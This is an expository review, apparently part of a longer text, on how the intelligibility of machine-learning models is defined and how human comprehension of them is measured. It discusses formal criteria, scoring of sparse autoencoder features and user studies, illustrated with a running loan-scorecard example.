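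First, the model and the reader must agree on what the concepts mean. Barbiero and colleagues test this by looking at how scores change, since a single score such as "size 1.3" means little by itself. If the reader thinks an apple has become larger, the model's score for size must go up too. They tried a version of this test on models that process images and text, using copies of one picture with increasing amounts of red. Two of the models, Moondream2 and Qwen2, sometimes changed their answer about which of two pictures was redder when the pictures swapped places.

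The shared concepts must also determine the output, so the model must give the same output for any two inputs that match on all of them. Suppose postcode was not among the shared concepts. The bank's model would fail this requirement if its decision about an applicant changed with her postcode while her income, payments and debts stayed the same.

The remaining condition is that the model combines the concepts only in ways that the reader can handle. For a reader who can reason about straight-line relationships, the check is whether the average of the outputs a little above and a little below any point equals the output at that point:

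½ [f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)] = f(c)

The function f(c) = 3c passes. The function f(c) = c² does not, because the left side comes to c² + δ².

Barbiero and colleagues show why this condition is needed with the example of a rule that joins a thousand conditions with "and". Every part of the rule could be well defined, they write, "yet no human can meaningfully process it". The rule would meet the other two conditions if its terms were familiar and nothing else affected the output, so the example shows that a rule can have clear parts and still be too long to follow.

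If a rule approves only applicants who meet all of a thousand conditions, how hard it is to follow depends on what the reader is trying to do. She can explain a refusal by finding one failed condition, but to confirm an approval she has to check all thousand. Predicting the rule's decisions may be very easy. If each condition holds for 99% of applicants, independently of the rest, the rule approves about one applicant in 23,000, so a reader who always answers "refuse" will almost never be wrong. The difficulty also depends on how the conditions are related. If they require each of a thousand payments to have arrived on time, the whole rule amounts to "no late payments", which anyone can follow. A thousand unrelated conditions would have no such summary. The number of conditions therefore matters less than whether the reader has a concept that covers them.

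The straight-line check also doesn't limit size, since a weighted sum of a thousand concepts passes it just as a weighted sum of three does. The framework can require a model to ignore particular concepts, but someone has to decide which ones, and how many to keep. Barbiero and colleagues built language models that combine 623 concepts in a weighted sum, and they count these as meeting the condition. They are more cautious about Steerling-8B, a language model that another group built around some 33,000 labelled concepts. Its predictions depended almost entirely on about 500 of them, which Barbiero and colleagues say is still too many for a person to inspect easily. They could force it to rely on 16, but it then performed worse.

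The condition about shared meanings is the proposal's most useful addition to the older counts. In their comparison of methods, Barbiero and colleagues mark ordinary linear models and decision trees as failing all three conditions, because these models assume that their inputs match the reader's concepts. This seems harsh on the bank's scorecard, but it points to a risk that counting rules would not reveal. If the software computes "steady income" as twelve payments from the same employer, a freelancer with regular earnings fails a test that every loan officer would expect her to pass.

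### Scoring the parts of a neural network

Most neural networks do not come with a list of concepts, so researchers look for concepts inside them. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to re-express the first network's internal activity as a long list of features, with only a few active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of late payments. Research on networks with fewer connections, and on circuits within networks, has a similar aim. There are far too many features for people to study one by one, so researchers mostly use language models to interpret them. One model, the explainer, writes a short description of a feature based on passages in which it is active. Another, the scorer, uses the description to predict how the feature will behave on new text. A good prediction counts as evidence that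 the feature is intelligible.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, examined four versions of this score:

- **Simulation:** the scorer predicts how active the feature is on each piece of a text, and the score is the correlation with its actual activity.
- **Detection:** the scorer decides which passages activate the feature, and the score is an AUC, as for the pneumonia models.
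- **Fuzzing:** the scorer judges whether marked words in a passage fit the description.
- **Purity:** the scorer rates how well passages match the concept, and the score shows whether the feature is most active on the ones that do.

They applied these scores to features from two language models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. They varied the design of the autoencoder and four scoring choices: the collection of text, the random draw of passages from it, the explainer and the wording of the description. For all four scores and both models, the scoring choices together accounted for more of the variation than the design did. The design should matter more than these arbitrary choices, because researchers often use the scores to compare designs. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw of passages alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the design for less than 7%.

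Comparing the total of four sources of variation with a single source favours this result, but the 59% comes from the random draw alone. The intraclass correlation also supports the conclusion. It is the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features, so it is near 1 if each feature gets much the same score every time. When only the random draw changed, it was about zero for simulation and for purity, and below 0.2 for detection. When only the wording of the description changed, it was 0.86 and 0.93 for simulation on the two models. The scorer was evidently responding to what the descriptions meant, but the result for any one feature depended heavily on which passages were drawn. Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording changed.

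A stable average can hide unstable rankings of individual features. Across four collections of text, the mean detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. But for simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features on one random draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as two lists picked by chance. With 250 features, two such chance lists share fewer than one feature on average. A researcher who selects the most intelligible features for closer study may therefore be selecting features that scored well by chance.

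Some of the variation could be genuine, since a feature that responds to computer code might well score badly on Wikipedia, but scores also disagreed between two collections of general web text. Van der Ben and colleagues used one scorer, one layer of each language model, and between 100 and 267 features per condition, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. They suggest repeating the scoring on several random draws and treating the results with caution if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5. Passing that check would show that a score is repeatable, but not that a person could use the description, because the scorer in these experiments was Gemini Flash, a language model.

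### Whether intelligibility needs a reader

Leblanc argues that intelligibility is an opinion, since two people judging the same model may have completely different ideas of how it works. Barbiero and colleagues agree that people with different needs may choose different conditions for intelligibility. But they argue that once the conditions are fixed, how far a model meets them is a formal property that doesn't have to be tested on users.

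Leblanc's conclusion goes too far. People who know Portuguese can read a manual written in it and most others can't, and this is a fact, not an opinion. Intelligibility can likewise depend on the reader and still be a matter of fact. Räz also requires that people be able to teach one another to understand a model and check that they do, so merely feeling that one has understood it is not enough.

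The formal approach relies on a description of the reader that mathematics can't verify. Mathematics can establish that a model uses only three inputs or that its output is a weighted sum, whoever is reading, but not that loan officers use the word "steady" as it is used in the model, or that they can keep seven conditions in mind. If the description of the reader is wrong, a model can meet every formal condition and still be impossible to follow for the people who have to use it.

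A few comparisons hold for almost any reader. Someone who can work through an ensemble of trees can also work through any one of them, because each tree is part of the ensemble. Most models are not related in this way, and a statistician may find a weighted sum easier to follow than a tree while a nurse finds the opposite. Lipton asks that any claim about interpretability fix a specific definition, and that definition should name both the reader and the task. For example, "the scorecard is intelligible" could mean "a loan officer with an hour's training can work out any of its decisions by hand in a minute", which the bank can check by asking some loan officers to try.

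## Human comprehension: what a person can show they have grasped

When a bank asks its loan officers to work through a scorecard by hand, it tests the officers as well as the scorecard. If nine out of ten officers succeed, the scorecard's form is probably not why the tenth failed. The bank can test what the tenth officer is able to do, though it can't directly observe what she has understood.

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, argue for defining a person's understanding of an AI system by the person's abilities. They sort these abilities into six groups: recognizing, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. Experiments can measure abilities because they show up in behaviour, whereas researchers cannot directly observe understanding if it is purely mental, as some philosophers hold.

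With the scorecard, it is fairly easy to test whether an officer can predict the decision on a new applicant, work out how the decision would change if the applicant paid off a debt, state the rule in her own words, or pick out decisions that are likely to be wrong. People need different abilities depending on their role. Speith and colleagues give the example of a system that ranks job applicants. A rejected applicant wants to understand one output, the hiring manager needs to know how the system generally uses information about applicants, and a developer who wants to improve the system needs to know how the code produces the ranking.

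Knowing that something is so also differs from knowing how to act on it. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) calls the first "comprehension" and the second "enabledness", whereas "comprehension" here covers both. Its example is a short program that prints the song "99 bottles", repeating the verse and counting down while the counter is above zero. Someone with shallow knowledge of the program knows that it prints the song, while someone with deeper knowledge notices that it will eventually print "1 bottles". Changing the program to start at 77 takes only shallow know-how, but fixing the grammar takes more. A person could notice the mistake without being able to fix it, or change 99 to 77 without knowing why the program stops. Similarly, a loan officer might recite the scorecard's pass mark but be unable to tell a refused applicant what to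 change.

### Applying a model to new cases

In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) define the comprehensibility of a program for a population as the mean accuracy with which people from that population apply it to new cases, after studying it briefly and without seeing it again. They took the idea from school reading tests, in which children read a passage and then answer questions, some of which require inference. The definition measures intelligibility, which depends on both the program and the kind of reader, by averaging individual scores, each of which is evidence of one person's comprehension.

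Muggleton and colleagues also define inspection time, the mean time people spend studying a program before they apply it. Time is easier to measure than understanding, and people might spend longer on a program that confuses them. To check this, they gave 78 cognitive science students four short programs that defined family relations, such as "grandparent" and "ancestor", under the meaningless label p. The students answered seven questions about each program. Those who took longer tended to get fewer answers right, with a correlation of −0.38. Differences in time therefore account for only about 14% of the variation in scores, which is too little for time to replace the test. The experiment also didn't follow the definitions strictly, because the clock ran until the students had answered all seven questions, and they saw the program again when they reached the first one.

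In a second experiment, the programs described an invented kind of chemistry, so that students couldn't rely on what they knew about families. One group of 22 studied examples and tried to work out the rule, and only one succeeded. The other 21 then averaged 1.76 correct answers out of seven. They averaged 5.24 after reading the rules that the learning program Metagol had found from the same examples. A separate group of 21, who saw the rules without first trying to find them, averaged 4.33. The explanation therefore improved scores by 2.57 questions between the groups (4.33 − 1.76) and by 3.48 within the first group, though practice may account for part of the within-group gain. Metagol met Michie's ultra-strong criterion by either measure.

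*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) defines one model as more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it. The paper separates this from whether a model fits what people already know and whether they find it convincing. For example, anyone could apply a model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones, but nobody should believe it. A model that gives the same answer in every case is even easier to apply, and people will make no mistakes with it.

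### Allowing for guesses

Raw scores can mislead, because a person can often predict a model's outputs well just by giving its most common answer. A fairer measure compares her score with the score that this strategy would earn:

share of the gap closed = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

At the bank, that baseline is 24 of the 40 test cases for both models. The reader predicted 34 cases correctly for the scorecard, which closes (34 − 24) / (40 − 24) = 62.5% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. She predicted 24 correctly for the ensemble, which closes none of it. The raw scores of 85% and 60% make the difference look much smaller.

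The share of the gap a reader has closed depends on the baseline. Someone who doesn't know the approval rate and tosses a coin would expect only 20 correct answers, and against that baseline the ensemble's reader has closed a fifth of the gap. However, a reader needs only a few examples to notice that a model approves more people than it refuses, so 24 is the safer baseline. With only 40 cases, the margin of error on 34 correct answers is about 4.5 either way, so the true share of the gap closed could be from about a third to nine tenths.

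The correction works badly when a model nearly always gives the same answer. If the scorecard approved 95% of applicants, a reader who always answered "approve" would get 38 out of 40 right, and a reader who got 39 right would be credited with half the possible improvement for one more correct answer. For a model that always approves, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Experimenters can avoid this by choosing test cases so that each output comes up equally often.

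Guessing also complicates the results of the chemistry experiment. Five of its seven questions required students to judge whether a relation held, so tossing a coin would earn 2.5 correct answers on those alone, more than the 1.76 that students averaged before they saw the rules. They probably scored lower because some admitted that they didn't know. If a test allows that answer, people who give it will score lower than people who guess, unless the scoring corrects for guessing.

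### Predicting outputs from better and worse explanations

In a forward simulation test, a person predicts a model's output. Researchers have used such tests on models ranging from formulas for apartment prices to language models. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used forward simulation to test whether people understand a model better when the explanations they see are more faithful. Developers often assume so when they choose an explanation method for its high faithfulness score.

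So that people couldn't rely on what they already knew, Baer and colleagues generated curves of 200 points, each of which combined random ups and downs with one added feature 30 points long. If the feature was a peak, the curve belonged to class A, and if it was a valley, to class B. The random part contained peaks and valleys of about the same size, so the added feature was hard to find by eye. As an explanation, coloured highlighting on each curve marked the stretch that an AI system had supposedly used, but there was no AI system. The experimenters set each classification themselves, so they knew exactly how correct each explanation was.

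The experimenters divided 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree into four groups. In one group, the highlighting covered exactly the right stretch. In the other three, the experimenters moved it sideways so that 85, 70 or 55% of it overlapped with the right stretch. Each participant predicted the class of 20 practice curves and learned the AI's supposed answer after each one. They then did the same for 20 test curves without feedback. Half the curves belonged to each class, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

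| Correctness of the explanations | People | Mean accuracy on the test | Share of the gap closed | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 38% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 25% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 9% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 5% | 2 |

People who saw fully correct explanations clearly did better than those whose explanations were 70 or 55% correct. The comparison between 100 and 85% was inconclusive, since the data fit anything from a fall in accuracy of about 15 points to a rise of about two. Between 70 and 55%, the results rule out a fall of ten points or more. Baer and colleagues see signs of a threshold somewhere between 100 and 70%, below which further errors in the explanation make no difference. The evidence for this is weak, because accuracy fell by 6.6 points from 100 to 85% and by 8.1 points from 85 to 70%, which looks like a steady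 decline. At 70%, accuracy was also so close to the level expected from guessing that it had little room to fall further.

The averages also don't show how differently people did. Among the 51 who saw fully correct explanations, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly, a score that guessing would produce about 0.6% of the time. Most of the others scored close to chance, so very few people were near the group's mean of 0.690. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right. The standard deviation in the 55% group was 0.125, barely above the 0.112 expected if everyone had guessed at random. Less correct explanations mainly reduced the number of people who understood anything, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

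Baer and colleagues can't say why so many people failed with perfect explanations. Part of the reason may be that the highlighting showed participants where to look but left them to discover that a peak meant one class and a valley the other. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across the four groups described only the highlighted areas, not the curve underneath. Every group received explanations, so the experiment can't show whether a poor explanation is worse than none.

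### Stating the rule

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Only 14 of the 51 people given fully correct explanations mentioned peaks and valleys, the right pattern. Twelve of those 14 had predicted at least 16 curves correctly, so people who could state the rule could usually apply it. Predicting well was a much less reliable sign that someone could state the rule. Of the 23 people who predicted that many curves correctly, 12 named the right pattern, nine named a wrong one and two found none.

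In the 85% group, 17 people named the right pattern, but only eight of them reached 16 correct predictions. The other nine may have known the rule but misapplied it because the highlighting was slightly off. The answers were also coded imprecisely. A brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct, and the two people who classified the answers initially disagreed about 27 of the 200.

The nine people who predicted well but named the wrong pattern may have learned something they couldn't put into words, or they may have learned a wrong rule that usually gives the right answer. In the experiment by Muggleton and colleagues, for example, several students thought the "grandparent" program meant "grandfather", a rule that gives wrong answers only for grandmothers. The 23 students who gave this program a wrong name still answered an average of 5.04 of the seven questions correctly, compared with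 6.56 for the 50 who named it correctly. The difference was larger for "ancestor", at 3.08 against 5.75. Fewer than half of the students recognised the "ancestor" program, which refers to itself because an ancestor is either a parent or the parent of an ancestor.

The same can happen with the scorecard. Suppose about 57% of applicants pass each of its three tests, independently of the others, which gives an approval rate of about 60%. A reader who wrongly believes that only steady income counts will predict about 75% of the decisions correctly, or 30 out of 40, and close more than a third of the gap. Testing her on more cases of the same kind would only confirm her score. To expose the mistake, the bank should pick applicants on whom her rule and the real one disagree, such as people with a steady income who fail both of the other tests, because she would predict all of those decisions incorrectly.

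Testing a person on random cases shows how well she will predict the model in ordinary use, but carefully chosen cases are better for finding out which rule she has in mind. Asking her to state the rule can help in choosing those cases, but her answer alone is weak evidence that she understands it, since she could repeat a sentence from the manual without being able to use it.

### Predicting the effect of a change

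In counterfactual simulation, a person predicts how a model's output will change if the input changes, or looks for a change to the input that will alter the output. Suppose the scorecard refuses an applicant who has one point. Passing either of the other tests would get her approved, and an officer who understands the scorecard can tell her so. An applicant with no points would have to pass two tests, so no single change would be enough.

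Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, compared both kinds of simulation for two common forms of explanation. Participants saw wines or mushrooms described by six attributes and predicted which of two neutral labels a neural network would give each one. One group learned from rules, shown as a small decision tree, another from weights to multiply by the attributes and add up, and a third from a mixture. The tree and the weights only approximated the network, and the researchers chose cases so that these approximations matched its output 90% of the time. Each of the 340 participants made 40 predictions and then tried 40 times to reverse the network's output by changing one attribute. In some trials the explanation was on the screen, and in others participants had to remember it. The researchers had excluded another 300 people who failed a screening test, so the results describe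 people who could already read the explanations.

Rules were much easier to use than to remember. Participants predicted 78.7% of the outputs for mushrooms and 74.8% for wines with the tree in view, but 63.9% for both without it. People who had learned from weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in front of them. Which explanation worked better therefore depended on the task and on whether people could see the explanation. With it in view, participants predicted 78.7% of the mushroom outputs using rules and 65.6% using weights. From memory, they predicted 72.3% of the wine outputs using weights and 63.9% using rules. Under the definition by Muggleton and colleagues, people may not look at the program again, so weights would be the better explanation for wines. That definition suits people who have to work from memory, such as a loan officer answering questions on the telephone,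 but not people who can consult the rules as they work.

To find out how people reasoned, Rawshan and colleagues had earlier asked 24 students to think aloud. With rules, the students followed the branches of the tree one question at a time. When working from memory, they had to recall an attribute and a threshold at every step, and some recalled the wrong one. With weights, some students did rough sums, focusing on the largest terms. Others ignored the numbers and remembered only whether each attribute counted for or against a label, then judged by eye whether its value was high or low. This probably explains why performance with weights held up so well without the screen, since a direction is easier to remember than a threshold and its place in a tree.

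The researchers then built a program, CoXAM, to imitate these ways of reasoning. Its simulated readers remember a fact better if they have used it often or recently, and they choose the way of reasoning with the highest value:

V = U − γT

Here U is the probability of a correct answer, T is the time it takes in seconds, and γ is that reader's penalty for each second. Suppose judging by direction is right 75% of the time and takes 11 seconds, while following the tree is right 73% of the time and takes 9 seconds. If γ is 0.02, the values are 0.53 and 0.55, so the reader follows the tree even though it is less accurate. CoXAM's simulated readers made this kind of choice for wines when they had both forms of explanation.

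Across 12 combinations of data, explanation and viewing conditions, the simulated readers' accuracy correlated at 0.91 with that of real people. The researchers had adjusted the program to fit each participant's answers, so this correlation is less impressive than it sounds. A close match in accuracy also doesn't prove that people reached their answers the way the program did. CoXAM is more useful for suggesting hypotheses to test, such as its estimate that participants with rules repeated an earlier change in about 43% of the counterfactual trials.

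Participants were less successful at changing outputs than at predicting them. For wines, those given weights succeeded in 43.6% of trials and those given rules in 26.8%, while for mushrooms the two forms did not differ significantly. Rawshan and colleagues conclude that counterfactual tasks are harder because people have to reason backwards. This is plausible, but the two scores aren't comparable. Guessing gives 50% on the prediction task, but the baseline for the other task is unknown until someone works out how often a random change to one attribute would reverse the network's output. A score of 26.8% would show some understanding if random changes succeeded in 10% of cases, but not if they succeeded in 30%.

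Inaccurate explanations may also have caused some of the failures. A participant could read the tree correctly, move an attribute just past the threshold and still fail, because the network's output changes at a different point. In the simulations, readers who went further past the threshold succeeded more often, which suggests that such mismatches were common. Scoring each attempt against both the explanation and the network would separate participants' misreadings from errors in the explanation.

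### Feeling that one understands

People's own reports that they understand a model can be unreliable, although they are much easier to collect than test results. Baer and colleagues collected both. Among people given fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Among those given explanations that were only 55% correct, 37% still agreed, although the group's predictions were hardly better than guesses.

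Participants rated the explanations on five statements about qualities such as completeness and helpfulness, as well as understanding. In the fully correct group, people who gave higher ratings also tended to predict better, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.43. In the other groups, most of the correlations were close to zero. Even in the fully correct group, the ratings of people who scored below 16 out of 20 had almost no relation to their scores. Self-ratings were therefore least informative about people who hadn't understood, the ones a bank would most need to identify. However, the groups were small, and Baer and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance. Speith and colleagues cite similar evidence from experiments in 2002, in which Rozenblit and Keil asked people to explain how ordinary objects work and found that they had consistently overestimated their understanding.

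People can also be wrong about what an explanation contains. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people four kinds of explanation for models that predicted the risk of a disease. All four described the model correctly. For each one, participants judged two claims as true, false or impossible to infer from the explanation. The explanation settled only one of the claims. For example, a bar chart of each measurement's overall importance to the model showed whether glucose was the most important, but not whether a higher body mass index would raise or lower the predicted risk.

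Participants did much better on claims that the explanations settled than on claims they left open. On the settled claims, they did best with a coloured map that showed how one person's prediction would change as two of her measurements varied. With the map, 85% judged the claim correctly, compared with 68% for the bar chart, 53% for a sentence describing a change that would alter the prediction, and 50% for the full model. On the open claims, the best result was 39%, for the sentence. Many people concluded from the map that its two measurements were the most influential of the seven, although the researchers had picked them at random from those the model used. The map and the bar chart were the easiest to understand, but people also drew the most unsupported conclusions from them.

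These scores need a correction for guessing too. "Impossible to infer" was the right answer to four of the eight claims, but participants chose it only 1.9 times on average. Someone who never chose it and guessed between "true" and "false" would, on average, get half of the settled claims right and none of the open ones. The 50% for the full model is therefore no evidence of understanding, and some of the errors on open claims may come from a general reluctance to choose "impossible to infer". Each person also saw only one open claim for each kind of explanation, so differences between the kinds may depend on how tempting that claim was.

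On settled claims, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong. But on open claims, with the bar chart and the full model, people who drew an unfounded conclusion were more confident than those who saw that the explanation didn't support one. With the other two kinds of explanation, the two groups' confidence didn't differ significantly. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits alongside it. On the bar chart, a note that the bars don't show direction might be enough.

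A person who finds an explanation convincing may still be unable to use it. Fürnkranz and colleagues collected about 3,000 judgements from 390 people on which of two rules was more plausible. Participants showed no general preference for shorter rules, and in two of the four subject areas they slightly preferred longer ones. A longer rule may seem better supported but be harder to apply.

### Spotting errors, and what each test misses

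Recognising a model's mistakes is the ability that matters most to someone deciding whether to follow its advice, but it reveals the least about how well that person understands the model. Chen and colleagues point out that when there are only two possible answers and a person can see the model's output, knowing whether the output is wrong amounts to knowing the right answer. If the model approves an applicant and a loan officer correctly marks this as an error, she has correctly judged that the applicant won't repay, and she may have done so from her experience with borrowers alone.

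Chen and colleagues also argue that explanations derived from a model can help people predict its outputs, but can't help them spot its errors unless they have knowledge of their own. The asthma rule, for example, looked wrong only to people who already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

The tests therefore measure different abilities, and a good score on one of them can't stand in for the rest:

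| Test | What a good score shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | The person can predict outputs for cases like those in the test | A wrong rule that usually gives the same answers |
| Counterfactual simulation | The person can find or predict changes that alter an output | Reliance on one change that often works |
| Stating the rule | The person can put the rule into words | Whether she can apply it, or knows more than she can express |
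| Spotting errors | The person knows when not to rely on the model | Whether she knows how the model works |
| Self-rating | The person feels that she understands | Whether she does |

The bank can choose tests to match its employees' work. Officers who explain refusals need to do well on counterfactual questions. Some of these should be about applicants with no points, because an officer who tells everyone to pay down their debts will be right about many of the other applicants. An auditor should be able to state the rule and then predict the outcomes of cases where common misreadings of it give a different answer. A developer would need to show more than this, and none of these experiments required people to repair a model or build a better one, which Speith and colleagues include under intervening and designing. A developer could pass every test in the table and still not know how to rewrite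 the scorecard's income test so that it stops failing freelancers with regular earnings.

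## How intelligibility and comprehension come apart

Researchers have found cases where people could see how a simple model worked but did no better at their work with it, and cases where people learned from a model whose workings nobody could follow.

### Apartment prices with the formula in view

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The researchers registered their hypotheses before each experiment. All participants saw the same apartments and the same eight facts about each, such as its floor area and distance from the subway. In the first three experiments, the model used either two of these facts or all eight, and participants saw either its weights or a black box. Every version gave the same prediction,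 to the nearest 100,000 dollars, for all but one of the test apartments, so differences in participants' behaviour had to come from how the model looked.

The two-input version fits on one line:

price in dollars = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the selling price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model overprices such apartments because it adds the same amount for every bathroom. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for 649,000 dollars, but the two-input model priced it at 1.19 million. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The same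 model prices it at 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = 1,516,000 dollars, including 700,000 for the second and third bathrooms.

The paper's test statistics can be used to calculate the effects in standard deviations, which measure how much participants in the same group typically differ. For predicting the model's output, the table compares people who saw the two-input formula with everyone else who had a model. For following the model on ordinary apartments, it compares the same people with those who had the eight-input black box. For catching the model's mistake on the three-bathroom apartment, it compares everyone who saw weights with everyone who did not.

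| Experiment | People | Predicting the model | Following the model | Catching its mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York prices | 1,250 | 0.88 better | No clear difference (0.06) | 0.19 worse |
| Prices cut to a tenth | 750 | 0.98 better | No clear difference (0.06) | 0.34 worse |
| Own estimate before seeing the model | 999 | Not tested | No clear difference (0.09) | No clear difference (0.01) |
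| Two-input model, no warning | 397 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.37 worse |
| Two-input model, with a warning | 403 | Not tested | Not tested | No difference (0.00) |

The formula clearly helped people predict the model. With an effect of 0.88, the average person who saw it did better than about four in five of those who didn't. But showing the weights helped only when there were few of them. In the first experiment, it reduced errors by about 0.6 standard deviations for the two-input model and, if anything, increased them by about 0.2 for the eight-input model. This fits the poor results Xuan and colleagues got when they showed people a full model.

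People who could predict the model's output didn't follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, their estimates were less accurate than the model's, so they would have done better to copy it. The third experiment used another measure, weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from her first estimate towards the model's. If she starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000, the weight is 0.5. This measure showed no clear difference between the two-input formula and the eight-input black box either.

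Seeing the formula also made people slightly worse at catching the model's mistake. In the first experiment, participants who saw the weights gave estimates for the three-bathroom apartment that were about $37,000 closer to the model's inflated price than those of participants who didn't. The difference is only about 2.5% of the price, but most people would expect a visible formula to help here. For the real two-bathroom apartment, people with any version of the model gave worse estimates than people with no model.

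Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose these two apartments by reading the model's weights, which showed that it would put an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms. They point out that spotting this would have been harder with a black box. The model's form therefore helped people looking for its faults, but not people trying to price apartments.

### Why people missed the extra bathrooms

The researchers suspected that a screen full of weights and sums overloaded people with information, so they may not have noticed that an apartment had three bathrooms and one bedroom. They also considered whether participants' own guesses of the model's prediction influenced their price estimates, because those guesses stayed visible in the first two experiments. Participants who had seen the formula guessed accurately, so the number they saw while estimating was high. In the third experiment, participants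 estimated every price before they had heard of the model, and seeing the weights did no harm.

The fourth experiment was designed to separate these causes. Participants did not have to guess the model's prediction, and half of them saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, which they were asked to consider. Without the warning, participants who saw the formula again stayed closer to the inflated price than those who did not, so having to guess the prediction can't fully explain the effect. With the warning, this difference disappeared for the three-bathroom apartment. For an even more unusual apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the difference fell from 0.35 to 0.16 standard deviations, a drop that could be due to chance.

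This is good evidence that people who saw the formula failed to notice something, but weaker evidence that too much information was the reason. The formula has only two weights. Overload should do more harm with eight, but in the first two experiments the harm from showing the weights did not differ significantly between the two-weight and eight-weight models. Perhaps people who can check a calculation stop asking whether it makes sense, and a warning would help with that too.

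Whatever the cause, the remedies are easy to apply. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking them for their own estimate first, and hiding the model's workings until someone asks for them. A bank could do all of this with its scorecard. For instance, the loan officer could write down her own decision before she sees the points.

### What makes a set of rules slow to use

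A rule set can be complicated in several ways, and some are harder on the reader than others. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), participants used rules about the meals or medicines that suit imaginary aliens, so that they couldn't rely on what they already knew. They could see the rules while they predicted a recommendation, checked whether a given one was right, or judged whether changing one fact would affect the answer. The researchers made the rules longer, repeated terms more often, or added intermediate concepts. An intermediate concept in a bank's rules might be "reliable payer", meaning a person with a steady income and no missed payments.

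| Change to the rules | Extra time per question |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| One more item in each rule's output | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| One more intermediate concept | about 6 seconds |
| Defining the concepts separately by name | 8 to 13 seconds |
| One more repetition of a relevant term | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds, possibly chance |

The ranges cover the two settings, meals and medicines. After correction for the number of tests, the effect of intermediate concepts was clear in both settings, but the effects of length were clear in only one.

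Lage and colleagues had expected names to help by shortening each line, but people were faster when the full condition appeared in the line where they needed it. This may not contradict Michie's hope that good vocabulary would make machine-made rules readable, because a chess player already knows what a word like "adjacent" means. A reader who meets "reliable payer" for the first time has to find its definition and come back. Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether the result holds for familiar concepts and for names that the rules use many times.

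None of these kinds of complexity had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably made up for harder rules by taking longer. The type of question mattered much more. In the experiments on length, the odds of a correct answer about a changed fact were only about a fifth to a quarter of the odds for a plain prediction. The researchers also excluded everyone who couldn't pass a short practice test, which left 367 of the 900 recruits. Those who remained could still use more complicated rule sets, but more slowly. The extra time would matter to a clerk with customers waiting, though it might not to an auditor with a week to spare.

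### The cognitive window

People who have to learn a rule and apply it from memory can't make up for its complexity by rereading it. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) tested whether a machine's explanation could leave such people worse off than no explanation. Using the subtraction from Michie's ultra-strong criterion, they called an explanation harmful if the result was negative. They proposed that an explanation helps only if its rules fall within a "cognitive window" with two bounds.

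One bound concerns learning. Ai and colleagues assume that a learner searches through possible sets of rules for one that fits, and that a set of rules does harm if there are too many possibilities to search. The number of possible sets is

mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

where n is the number of rules, m the number of templates a rule can follow, p the number of basic terms, and j the largest number of conditions in a rule. In their experiment m was 4, p was 2 and j was 2, which gives 4 × 2³ = 32 possibilities for each rule. Two rules allow 1,024 combinations, four allow about a million, and seven allow about 34 billion.

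For the other bound, which concerns use of the rules, Ai and colleagues add up the symbols a person has to handle while applying them. A noughts-and-crosses board counts as 10 symbols, one for the board and one for each square, and working out a single legal move takes 34. If applying the learned rules takes as many symbols as solving the problem from the basic rules of the game, the explanation brings no benefit.

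The researchers found no consistent effect in their first three trials, which used ordinary noughts and crosses with university students, German schoolchildren and online workers. Many of the adults already played well, and the explanations overwhelmed the children. The researchers then disguised the game as one in which players took turns to claim territories on three islands, and won by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. These wins correspond exactly to lines in noughts and crosses, but few players would recognise the similarity.

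A program called MIPlain had learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. To win in one, a player completes a line. A pair is two of a player's pieces in a line whose third place is free. To win in two, the player makes a move that gives them two pairs and leaves the opponent none, since the opponent can block only one. To win in three, the player makes a move that creates exactly one pair, which the opponent has to block, and then reaches a position that can be won in two. Written out in full, this last strategy takes seven rules.

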